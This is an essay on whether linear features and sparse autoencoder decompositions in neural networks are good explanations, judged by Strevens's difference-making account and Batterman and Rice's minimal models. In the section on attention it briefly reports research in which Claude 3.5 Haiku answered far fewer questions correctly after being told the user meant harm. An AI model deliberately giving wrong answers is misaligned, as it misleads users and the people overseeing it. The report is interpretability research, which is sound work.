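# Do linear features capture what makes a difference? Difference-maker and minimal-model accounts of explanation applied to neural networks

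## Linear features and what they leave out

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the structure of the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers, often billions of them, so a network can do a task well without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks work by looking inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and calls the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

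In many of the explanations this research produces, the researcher picks out a few directions in the network's internal state, says what each one stands for, and shows how they bring about some behaviour, leaving out the rest of the state. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when an explanation can leave details out. Michael Strevens holds that it should omit whatever makes no difference to the thing it explains. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice ask for a demonstration of why the missing details are irrelevant. Applying either view to a neural network requires knowing what the directions are and what falls outside them.

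### Activations and directions

Most of this work concerns language models, networks that read text in small pieces called tokens and predict the next one. At each of its layers, a language model computes an activation, a list of numbers, for each token and passes it to the next layer. In today's open models, the list has a few thousand numbers. It carries a lot of information about what the model is doing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls such lists of raw numbers opaque to a human reader.

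A list of 3,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,000 dimensions. A linear feature is a direction in that space whose strength on a given input stands for some property of the input. To calculate the strength, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. More recently, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its strength, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

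The word "feature" sometimes means a direction inside the model and sometimes a property in the world, such as being about a bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle (the internal item) and its content (what the item represents). From here on, "linear feature" refers to the vehicle.

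The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak form covers some features, and the strong form covers all of them. People often add that an activation is a sparse sum of these directions, meaning that only a few of the many available directions are present on any one input.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) doubt that the weak form is a hypothesis at all. The strong form can be refuted, and counterexamples to it have been found. But a defender of the weak form can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". They propose tying each claim to a particular model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset, since the answer can change with any of the four.

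The accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction in a model's activations, can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes. Probes for "black stone or white stone" were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. Results can also depend on the dataset. One set of word embeddings solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one.

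Lee and colleagues then state the hypothesis in two parts. A model linearly represents a feature, at a given location and over a given dataset, if some linear map recovers the feature from the activation with an average error of at most ε, a tolerance that the researcher sets. The model uses this representation if a specified edit to it produces the corresponding change in the output. A probe tests only the first part. Because of the tolerance, a claim of linear representation can be true even if the map does not recover part of the feature. The definition does not settle how large ε can be in an acceptable explanation.

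### Writing an activation as a sum

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network gives concepts directions that are almost at right angles to one another. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. If that is right, single neurons will not correspond to single concepts, and researchers need a tool to find the directions.

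The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns a long list of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. For an activation x it gives

x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + r

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, fᵢ is that latent's strength on this input, b is a constant list that is the same for every input, and r is the remainder. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the autoencoder's error as exactly this r, the activation minus its reconstruction. Training makes the squared length of r small, subject to a penalty or a rule that keeps most of the strengths at zero.

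Here is a toy case with three numbers and four latents. Let x = (3.5, 1.5, 1.5) and b = (0.5, 0, 0), and let the latents be

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0.6, −0.8, 0), d₄ = (0, 0.8, −0.6).

The strengths of x − b along the four directions are 3.0, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3. (Real autoencoders learn separate weights to compute these strengths.) One common design, the TopK autoencoder, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. With k = 2 the reconstruction is 3.0d₁ + 2.1d₂ + b = (3.5, 1.26, 1.68), which leaves r = (0, 0.24, −0.18). The squared length of r is less than one percent of the squared length of x − b.

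The equation holds whatever the network is like, because r is by definition the part that the other terms miss. Only the further claim that r is small, or that it does not matter, could be false. The remainder is also a property of the explanation rather than the network, since a different autoencoder, trained with more latents or a looser sparsity rule, would leave a different one. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether there is a single true decomposition, because autoencoders of different sizes split the same concept more or less finely, and which split is best may depend on what the researcher wants to do.

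In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the view that makes autoencoders necessary, arguing that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements in architecture, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models as well, much of the remainder comes from the autoencoder, and researchers could eliminate that remainder by studying the neurons directly.

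### Three things people call nonlinear structure

Critics often say that linear features omit nonlinear structure. That complaint covers three quite different omissions, and the remainder contains only some of what the features leave out.

Some features need several dimensions or a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds in the second. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. The best-known candidate is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. This feature is still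 linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional slice of the space, but it does not lie on a line. One study of recurrent networks, an older design, found a code that no low-dimensional slice contains.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a circle, such as one representing the days of the week, quite well. It tends to do so with many latents that point to different places around the circle. The remainder r may then be tiny, but the list of latents doesn't show how the days are arranged, for example that Sunday is next to Monday. Measuring r won't reveal this omission.

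A second omission is the part of the autoencoder's error that no linear map of the activation predicts. To isolate it, Engels, Smith and Tegmark took about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted the best linear map from x to r on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the model and the autoencoder. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

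The toy case shows why so much of an error might be linear. The remainder there is exactly 0.3d₄, a linear feature too weak to be included. An autoencoder that had never learned d₄ would miss it on every input, in proportion to how far the activation extends in that direction, and a linear map can predict that error. A remainder can therefore consist entirely of linear features. New autoencoders reconstruct nonlinear error worse than linear error and yield less interpretable latents when trained on it, which suggests that it contains fewer features that a bigger autoencoder would learn. The name "nonlinear error" is a little misleading, because the test shows only that a linear map from x fails to predict the error, not whether the network uses it as a code for anything.

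The third omission is in the later layers, which can combine features non-additively. Suppose a later unit adds the strengths of latents 1 and 2, subtracts 4, and outputs zero if the result is negative. On the toy activation it outputs 1.1, but with either latent alone it outputs zero. Someone could know every fᵢ exactly, with no remainder, and still not know that the two latents affect this unit only together.

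Attention, the operation by which a language model lets one token draw on information from others, works by multiplying, so interactions of this kind are built into it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When a sentence before each question said that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Features for harm at one place in the text interacted with a refusal feature at another, and their product reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Neither the harm features nor the refusal feature alone explains the wrong answers. The team asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, but it shows an interaction that a list of active features would have missed.

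### Editing an activation

Finding a direction does not show that the model uses it, so researchers edit activations and observe the output. Three edits are common. Ablation removes a component, or sets it to zero or to its average value. Removing latent 2 from the toy activation gives x − 2.1d₂ = (3.5, 0.24, −0.18). Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction, as in x + 5d₂ = (3.5, 4.5, 5.5). An interchange intervention replaces a value with the one it takes on another input. If a second input has strength 0.4 along d₂, the edited activation is x − 1.7d₂ = (3.5, 0.48, 0.14), and everything at right angles to d₂ is unchanged. An interchange uses a strength that some real input produces, whereas steering can push a feature to a value the model never reaches by itself.

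Researchers can also ablate the remainder by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the later layers on it. When they do, the model's predictions usually get worse.

Conclusions from such edits need care. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. If an edit at that layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

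### Silence and falsehood

An explanation can omit the remainder or describe it falsely. Philosophers of science call omission abstraction, as when someone calculates a cannonball's path without mentioning its colour, and false description idealization, as when someone sets air resistance to zero. Many, though, use "idealization" for any deliberate simplification, including omissions.

Work on linear features involves both abstraction and idealization, often in the same paper. The statement "This activation contains 3.0 of d₁ and 2.1 of d₂" is true but omits r, so it is an abstraction. "This activation is 3.0d₁ + 2.1d₂ + b" is an idealization because it falsely implies that r is zero. An account of the model's behaviour is also false if it is based on the reconstruction but presented as an account of the original. A researcher who lists seven latents for the days of the week without mentioning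 their order abstracts from the circle. Treating the seven as unrelated is an idealization, and so is assuming that features' effects simply add up, because that treats features as if they did not interact.

To defend an explanation that only leaves something out, one needs a reason to think that the missing part is irrelevant to the behaviour in question. To defend a false explanation, one also needs a reason to think that the falsehood does not spoil the conclusions drawn from it, for instance about what the model would do if someone changed a feature. An omission easily becomes a falsehood, because a reader who sees five features and an arrow to the output will naturally suppose that nothing else affects the output.

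One might hope that better tools will shrink the remainder until nobody needs to defend it. Anthropic's interpretability team once had a similar plan. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) recalls that the team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by decomposing the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that over the past year its priorities had moved towards research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the worry that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The older aim was also still far off. Anthropic had acknowledged that its method for tracing a model's reasoning captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short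 and simple prompts. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, had reported a similar turn at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Researchers will therefore have to work with partial explanations for some time, and Lindsey's team already relies on interpretability to investigate why models misbehave. When is it harmless for an explanation to leave out the remainder, and what would show that it is?

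## Strevens's view that explanations keep only what makes a difference

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science at New York University, set out his theory of explanation in the 2008 book *Depth* and summarised it in a short 2011 piece with the same title. Strevens (2011) describes a good explanation as the least detailed causal story that still makes the fact to be explained certain, or at least very probable. He calls this the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. If he is right, a researcher can leave out the remainder of an activation whenever it makes no difference to the behaviour being explained. He also gives a procedure for finding out whether it does.

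### Cutting a causal story down

Strevens starts from causal influence, by which he means whatever kind of dependence fundamental physics describes. He leaves open which theory of causation captures it best. When Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, the rock's mass and speed influence the breaking, but so do the temperature of the air and a light gust of wind, each of which slightly changes where the shards fall. A complete list of influences would be endless, and most of it would not help anyone understand why the window broke.

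To find the influences that matter, Strevens starts with true premises that causally entail the explanandum. The explanandum must follow logically from the premises, by steps that run in the same direction as the causes. Deducing a broken window from a rock's flight counts, but the reverse does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that Strevens leaves this idea of "mirroring" the causes largely intuitive. According to Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, the premises are usually the starting conditions, a law that connects them to the result, and a statement that nothing interferes.

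The next step is to remove a premise and check whether the explanandum still follows. If it does, the premise was unnecessary. If it doesn't, we look for a weaker premise from which it does. Suppose a rock always breaks this pane if it weighs at least 300 grams and hits at 8 metres per second or more, while lighter or slower rocks sometimes bounce off. Suzy's rock is grey, weighs 500 grams and hits at 12 metres per second. We can drop the colour, weaken "500 grams" to "at least 300 grams", and weaken "12 metres per second" to "at least 8". Any weaker condition on the weight or the speed would no longer guarantee a broken window. The difference-makers are that the rock was heavy enough and hit the pane fast enough.

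The exact weight and speed affected how the window broke, but they don't belong in an explanation of why it broke at all. An explanation of the pattern of cracks would have to include them.

Cutting as described so far can remove too much. "Either a heavy rock hit the window or a sonic boom did" is weaker than "a heavy rock hit the window", and the breaking still follows from it, but it is clearly a worse explanation. Strevens excludes it by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways a premise could be true must form one connected set, in which each physical process is a close neighbour of the next. Impacts at 8, 9 and 10 metres per second meet this requirement, but rock impacts and sonic booms together do not, because no chain of neighbouring processes joins them. For Strevens, fundamental physics determines which processes are neighbours.

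Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, points out that we have to compare whole processes, not only their beginnings. Two launches of a projectile might differ very slightly, yet in one the projectile strikes the window, and in the other it misses, breaks the sound barrier and shatters the glass with its sonic boom.

The last element is the framework, a set of facts that an explanation takes for granted. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, illustrates it with someone who survives a poisoning. If the question is why he survived, given that somebody poisoned him, the antidote is a difference-maker and the poison is part of the fixed background. A framework can also contain black boxes, parts of a system whose behaviour the explanation assumes but doesn't account for. Strevens exempts whatever is in the framework from the cohesion requirement. He accepts explanations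 that rely on a framework but ranks them below "standalone" explanations, which need none. A standalone explanation need not trace the causes further back in time, but it must show how its laws rest on lower-level processes, ultimately those of physics.

### Why a falsehood can be harmless

Under Boyle's law, the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature are inversely proportional. The standard explanation treats gas molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide, and as exerting no long-range forces on one another. These assumptions are false. Strevens argues that collisions change the path of every molecule but make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. A model can therefore misdescribe collisions without getting wrong anything that belongs in the explanation.

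In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens argues that a deliberate falsehood in a model can even be informative, because it is a forceful way to communicate that a detail doesn't matter to the explanation. Everyone who uses the ideal gas model knows that real molecules collide, so when a model without collisions succeeds, they learn that collisions are irrelevant to Boyle's law. An accurate model would have hidden this among its details.

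Weatherson reports that Strevens takes a statement loosely when it sets a factor to zero, in the way people read "Brazil is triangular". For example, an economist explaining why four competing petrol stations on one corner charge the same price assumes that customers can find out the prices at no cost. The assumption means only that the cost falls in a small range that includes zero. How small the range must be depends on what is being explained. A cost that is negligible for explaining the prices may be too large to ignore for explaining why the stations put up such big signs.

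An idealization of this kind needs support from outside the idealized model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes how physicists provide it for gases. They can derive a more accurate equation from statistical mechanics, adding one term after another to represent the interactions between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature, the added terms contribute almost nothing, and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. At high pressure they matter, and physicists need a different equation.

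Not everyone accepts that the falsehood only marks what is irrelevant. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that idealizations help people understand because they are false, since accurate detail would bury the pattern that the explanation is meant to reveal. She points out that scientists go on using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations to hand. Her view still imposes a condition close to Strevens's, though. An idealization tells us that the true state of affairs does not stop the phenomenon from fitting the pattern, and that has to be so. (Other philosophers think that many good models misdescribe the difference-makers themselves, a more serious problem for Strevens.)

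### A toy network

Strevens's examples come mostly from physics, biology and economics. The application to a neural network that follows is worked out here.

Imagine a small network that has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" or "are". At one layer, a linear feature for a singular subject has strength f = 4, and the remainder is a pair of numbers, r = (0.6, −0.8). The later layers turn these into a score L, the amount by which the network prefers "is" to "are":

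L = 2f + 0.5r₁r₂

For this input, L = 8 − 0.24 = 7.76. The network outputs "is" whenever L is above zero. The two parts of the remainder act only through their product, so this is also the kind of interaction that a list of features leaves out.

Suppose we want to explain why the network chooses "is". The premises are the formula, f = 4 and r = (0.6, −0.8). Suppose also that the length of the remainder, √(r₁² + r₂²), never exceeds 1 on the inputs of interest. Then r₁r₂ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the remainder can change L by at most 0.25. The network must choose "is" if 2f is greater than 0.25, that is, if f is above 0.125. We can therefore delete the premise that gives the remainder's value and weaken "f = 4" to "f is above 0.125". The remaining explanation is that the network chose "is" because the feature for a singular subject was strong enough.

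The explanation can leave out the remainder only because it keeps the limit on the remainder's length, either as a premise or as part of the framework. If the length could reach 6, r₁r₂ could be as low as −18, and L would then be 8 − 9 = −1, so f = 4 would no longer guarantee "is".

If the explanandum is instead that L is exactly 7.76, no condition on f alone entails it. The explanation must then include some information about the remainder, but not all of it, since any remainder with r₁r₂ = −0.48 gives the same score. Other explananda fall between these two, such as the fact that L is close to 8.

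| Explanandum | Condition on f | Condition on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The network chooses "is" | above 0.125 | length at most 1 |
| L is within 0.5 of 8 | between 3.875 and 4.125 | length at most 1 |
| L is exactly 7.76 | equal to 4 | r₁r₂ = −0.48 |

If the feature is weak, f = 0.1, and the remainder stays the same, then L = 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04 and the network outputs "are". If the remainder is r = (0.6, 0.8) instead, L = 0.44 and the network outputs "is". The feature has the same strength in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in output.

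Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on what is being explained and on the range of inputs. The same remainder is irrelevant to the choice at f = 4, relevant to the exact score at f = 4, and decisive for the choice at f = 0.1. Similarly, collisions between gas molecules are irrelevant to Boyle's law at low pressure but relevant at high pressure. A claim that a feature explains something must say what it explains, in addition to giving the details that Lee and colleagues want attached to any claim of linear representation. A feature could explain which verb the network chooses without explaining how confident the network is in that choice.

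Replacing r with zero turns the formula into L = 2f, which gives a score of 8 for the original input. This is an idealization in Strevens's sense. The score is slightly wrong, but the choice is right, and setting r to zero shows that the remainder did not matter to the choice. At f = 0.1 the same replacement gives 0.2 and the wrong choice, so it is misleading in that case.

Strevens calls changing a number in an accurate model, often to zero, a simple idealization. Some idealizations are harder to make. Biologists explain that the gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists where malaria is common because a single copy gives resistance to malaria. Their model leaves out genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes get passed on. But chance is part of how reproduction works, and there is no number for drift that one could set to zero. Some biologists instead derive the model by assuming that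 the population is infinitely large. Interactions between features may be more like drift than like air resistance. In the toy network one can remove the interaction by changing 0.5 to 0, but in a language model the multiplication is part of how attention works.

### How alike must the cases be?

Much of the criticism of the kairetic account concerns cohesion, and one complaint is that the requirement is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects some of Strevens's verdicts. He treats aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as neighbours, and likewise gases whose molecules repel one another according to different laws. But suppose Billy's rock shatters a bottle an instant before Suzy's arrives at the same spot. Strevens has to say that these two throws are not neighbours, even if the rocks and their paths are almost identical, because otherwise his procedure would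 count Suzy's throw as a cause. The Encyclopedia does not call these judgements obviously wrong, but it asks for a principled basis for making them, especially as people who offer explanations outside physics seldom know how the underlying physics works.

Hall raises a related problem with causal entailment, using a small network of five units he calls neurons, each of which either fires or does not. C and A fire together. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. E therefore fires because of C, and A is only a backup. However, the premise that A fires, together with the wiring and the laws, entails that E fires whether or not C does. Without the premise that A fires, the conclusion no longer follows, so A seems to qualify as a difference-maker. Hall adds that A can physically influence the manner in which E fires, so Strevens cannot exclude A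 for having no influence. If the remainder of an activation contained a backup of this kind, one could validly derive the model's behaviour from the remainder and still identify the wrong cause.

Potochnik objects that very different systems can share one explanation. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall for many kinds of animal, even though lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies are physically dissimilar. Strevens answers by putting the fact that one population preys on the other into the framework. The explanation is then acceptable, but inferior to one that describes the actual predation. In the book, he says he cannot see how to write a cohesion requirement that excludes "a rock or a sonic boom" but allows black boxes in a standalone explanation.

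Potochnik finds no sign that scientists regard such explanations as second best. Biologists constantly use properties such as fitness, camouflage and aggression, which take physically different forms in different species, and they rarely try to eliminate them. She would keep Strevens's frameworks and drop the ranking. The encyclopedia entry is somewhat sympathetic to Strevens here. If systems that differ greatly in their details reliably behave alike, we want to know how that happens, and a framework only assumes that they do. Batterman and Rice make answering that question central to their account.

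Weatherson is concerned with how specific an explanation should be. Suppose Sam is vomiting. We could say that Sam ate a carton of raw eggs, that Sam ate a carton of raw eggs bought at midday, or that Sam either ate the eggs or drank a bottle of vodka. The first explanation seems just right, and the Goldilocks problem, as Weatherson calls it, is to say why. The kairetic account has a neat solution. It leaves out the time of purchase because the vomiting follows without it, and it rules out the option with the vodka because that option isn't cohesive.

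The solution has trouble with explanations in economics. Oil companies that bid for drilling rights next to tracts they already hold make large profits on average, while companies without a neighbouring tract make roughly nothing and bid anyway. Economists explain this with a game in which one bidder knows what the tract is worth and the other does not. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the informed bidder offers half the tract's value, and the uninformed bidder bids a random amount up to half the highest possible value. The uninformed bidder expects to gain nothing, but if it stopped bidding, the informed one could win by bidding a penny, and it would be worthwhile for the uninformed bidder to bid again.

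Companies might arrive at this equilibrium in several ways. Their managers might be perfectly rational, they might worry that their plans will leak, or the companies with worse strategies might have gone bankrupt. These routes aren't cohesive, and so Strevens's account seems to condemn a good explanation. Weatherson considers three replies that he finds in the book:

- Some equilibrium explanations are cohesive. A ball released anywhere on the inside of a basin ends up at the bottom, and all its possible paths are fairly similar. Weatherson thinks that this is an accident of the example.
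- Economists might put the fact that companies reach equilibrium into the framework. Weatherson finds this too defeatist, because part of the appeal of such theories is that they explain why people reach equilibrium and stay there.
- One can refer to a process without being able to describe it, as when someone says that a thermostat keeps a room warm and means the particular thermostat on the wall. But the economists are explaining an average over many companies, each with its own route, and no single process is there to refer to.

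Weatherson concludes that cohesion should probably be judged from the standpoint of the science that gives the explanation, though he admits that nobody has yet said precisely what that means. Hall likewise suggests that processes count as similar if grouping them together best organizes what we know about causes in that field.

The Goldilocks problem also arises in the toy network. "f is above 0.125" is better than "f = 4", but "2f + 0.5r₁r₂ is above zero" is weaker still. The choice of "is" follows from this condition, and it covers more cases, so someone who always preferred the weakest condition would have to choose it. Cohesion does not exclude it, since one can pass gradually from any case that satisfies it to any other. Yet it merely restates the explanandum and puts the remainder back into the explanation.

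Strevens does allow explanations to trade some accuracy for generality, which would avoid this result. According to Potochnik, he lets an explanation of Mars's orbit omit the pull of the other planets, although it makes a slight difference to the exact orbit, because the explanation becomes more general. Similarly, a researcher could leave the few inputs with f near zero unexplained and state a condition that mentions only the feature. Potochnik objects that Strevens thereby separates making a difference from being relevant, and that some explanations of the orbit should include the other planets. She thinks what to include should depend on the interests of whoever is asking. A researcher looking for rare failures has good reason to care about the inputs with f near zero.

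### The same feature with different remainders

It is hard even to ask whether two activations with the same f and different remainders are cohesive by the strict standard, which is set by fundamental physics. The same network can run on chips of quite different designs, and the electrical processes in them may not be at all similar. A standalone explanation would have to describe the hardware. In practice, every explanation in terms of linear features takes the network's arithmetic for granted, so in Strevens's terms it depends on a framework. It seems no worse for that, and Potochnik's case against ranking such explanations below standalone ones is persuasive.

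If the arithmetic is part of the framework, the test can instead be whether the activations are neighbours in activation space. They are for the toy network with f = 4 and a remainder of length at most 1. The possible remainders fill a disc, so one can move from (0.6, −0.8) to (−0.6, 0.8) in small steps, and at each step the network computes L by the same formula and chooses "is".

But connection is a weak test. Weatherson notes that members of a connected set can be very different from each other, as long as a chain links them. Without the limit on length, r = (10, 10) belongs to the same connected set. At that point L = 8 + 50 = 58, and the network would have chosen "is" even with f at zero. It would be odd to explain the two choices in the same way, because the feature accounts for nearly all of the score in one and less than a seventh of it in the other.

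Hall's warning about whole processes also applies. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Two remainders that lie close together can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and then the later layers reach "is" by different routes. To show that the network does the same thing in both cases, a researcher has to check what the later layers do with the activations, not only how close the activations are.

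### Explanation methods that fail the test

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses this theory of idealization to judge another kind of AI explanation, in which a second, simpler model is built to explain a complex one. Its main example is LIME, which fits a linear equation to the complex model's behaviour around a single decision. LIME might attribute a bank system's refusal of a loan mainly to the applicant's high debt. The "features" here are facts about the applicant, and LIME does not use the model's activations.

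Critics say that such methods produce rationalizations. The simple model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different answers, so they doubt that it can provide much understanding. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people understand gases. He argues that idealizations can simplify, flag factors that make no difference, and focus attention on one causal pattern among many, and that LIME can do all three. He treats these benefits as fallible evidence that a misrepresentation is an idealization rather than a plain mistake, and he also wants the model to succeed in other ways, such as by making useful predictions.

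Sullivan accepts that these methods *aim* at what Strevens describes and asks whether they achieve it. Her cautionary example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which simplified the calculation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. That falsehood shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed it. To tell such cases from the ideal gas, Sullivan turns Strevens's entailment test into three possible rules:

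- **Map.** The explanation gives the same output as the original model for every input.
- **Elimination.** If one removes any of the factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the original model still reaches the same decision.
- **Prob.** One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME fails the first rule, and so does SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the input's features. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model about 85 percent of the time and LIME often did worse. She considers even 80 percent too low for a strong claim of causal entailment. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but the indirect evidence was unfavorable, because researchers had built classifiers whose most important feature neither LIME nor SHAP revealed.

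She also criticizes counterfactual methods, which identify a minimal change that would have reversed a decision, such as paying off a debt. The results can be true of the original model, but someone has to select a few changes from many possible ones, and different selections can contradict each other. People also use these methods both to explain a decision and to advise the applicant, and an idealization that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Similarly, whether the omission in the toy network was harmless depended on what was being explained.

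Sullivan's rules apply easily to linear features. One explanation of the toy network is that it chooses "is" when f is above zero and "are" when f is below zero. This explanation satisfies map except when f is between −0.125 and 0.125, where the remainder can reverse the choice. It satisfies prob if few inputs fall in that range. Elimination corresponds to ablating the remainder, which researchers already do.

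An explanation can pass elimination and still fall short of what Strevens asks. Let f = 0.1 and r = (0.6, 0.8). The network chooses "is", with L = 0.44. Deleting the remainder lowers L to 0.2, but the network still chooses "is", so the remainder looks irrelevant. With the same f and r = (0.6, −0.8), however, the network chooses "are". Deletion tests only one alternative value of the remainder, zero, but the premises of a causal entailment have to guarantee the explanandum for every value they allow. To show that they do, a researcher has to test many of the values the remainder takes on real inputs or prove a limit on how far it can move the output.

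## Batterman and Rice's view that explanations show why details do not matter

Strevens's procedure starts from a single event, such as the breaking of one window, whereas Batterman and Rice start from a pattern in which many systems with different details behave alike. Scientists often study such patterns with a minimal model, which is deliberately bare and behaves like a wide range of real systems while closely resembling none of them. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that such a model explains because scientists can show why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, not because the model has features in common with them.

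### A fluid on a grid

Their main example comes from the physics of fluids. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations for many kinds of flow, although the equations do not represent molecules. The lattice gas automaton is a computer model that imitates flow even less realistically. At each tick, every particle moves to a neighbouring point on a hexagonal grid, and particles that meet change direction by a fixed rule that preserves their number and total momentum. Averaged over many grid points, momentum in the model's flow through a pipe follows the same parabola as in a real liquid, greatest in the middle and falling towards the walls.

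Real molecules do not move on a grid or in time with one another, so it is odd that the model works. One answer is that the lattice gas and the liquid share the features that matter. Batterman and Rice call theories that give this kind of answer "common features accounts", and they include theories based on causes, mechanisms and difference-making. They agree that there are shared features. In both systems, particles affect only their neighbours, momentum is conserved, and the behaviour has certain symmetries. But a list of shared features doesn't tell us why those features matter and the grid does not. Batterman and Rice want answers to three questions:

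- Why are the shared features necessary for the behaviour?
- Why are all the other details, which the model omits or gets wrong, irrelevant to it?
- Why do very different systems have these features in common?

### Averaging the details away

Batterman and Rice use renormalization, a mathematical technique that removes small-scale detail step by step, to explain why many details of a fluid don't matter to its large-scale behaviour. A physicist divides a grid representing the fluid into blocks and replaces each block with an average. This produces a coarser system, possibly one that exists nowhere in nature, with the same large-scale behaviour. Repeating the step may eventually lead to a fixed point, a state that further averaging leaves unchanged. All the systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class. The averaging has removed the differences between them, so those differences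 can't have mattered to the large-scale behaviour.

Dice and coins are a much simpler case than a fluid. Let a coin score +1 or −1, and rescale the numbers on a die to also have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Adding two independent results and dividing by √2 keeps the average and variance the same but changes the shape of the distribution. One measure of shape, excess kurtosis, is 0 for the bell curve, −2 for the coin and about −1.27 for the die. Each round of combining results this way halves it. After ten rounds it is about −0.002 for the coin and −0.001 for the die, and both distributions are very close to a bell curve.

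The bell curve is the fixed point, since two results from a bell curve combine into another result from the same curve. Any distribution with a finite variance reaches it under repeated halving, so coins and dice belong to one universality class. Someone who studies large totals of dice by flipping coins has a minimal model, and the halving shows why it is safe to ignore the difference between coins and dice. It also shows that the model fails for distributions with infinite variance, which never reach the bell curve, and for totals of only two dice, whose distribution still looks quite unlike one.

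In *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice argues that scientists often explain patterns by finding a minimal model in the same universality class as many real systems with very different causes. Strevens could accept that the grid makes no difference to the parabola in a particular pipe, but Batterman and Rice want a single demonstration that such details make no difference across the whole class.

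### Lange's objections and McKenna's reply

The lattice gas and the liquid in a pipe belong to the same universality class, and neither has a special place in it. In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Marc Lange (2015) asks why the lattice gas should then explain the liquid and not the other way round. Scientists don't explain a simple model's behavior by pointing to a messy real system.

McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that neither explains the other. The pattern to be explained is that physically different systems flow alike, and the averaging procedure explains it. The success of the lattice gas prompts people to look for an explanation. McKenna cites Batterman's earlier point that "Why did this happen?" can be two questions. Someone who asks why a strut buckled may want to know the causal details of that case or why struts in general buckle at a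 critical load.

This answers the objection but departs from Batterman and Rice, who describe the models themselves as explanatory. On McKenna's reading, the explanation is the demonstration. His version is better because it doesn't depend on a special relation between a caricature and one real system.

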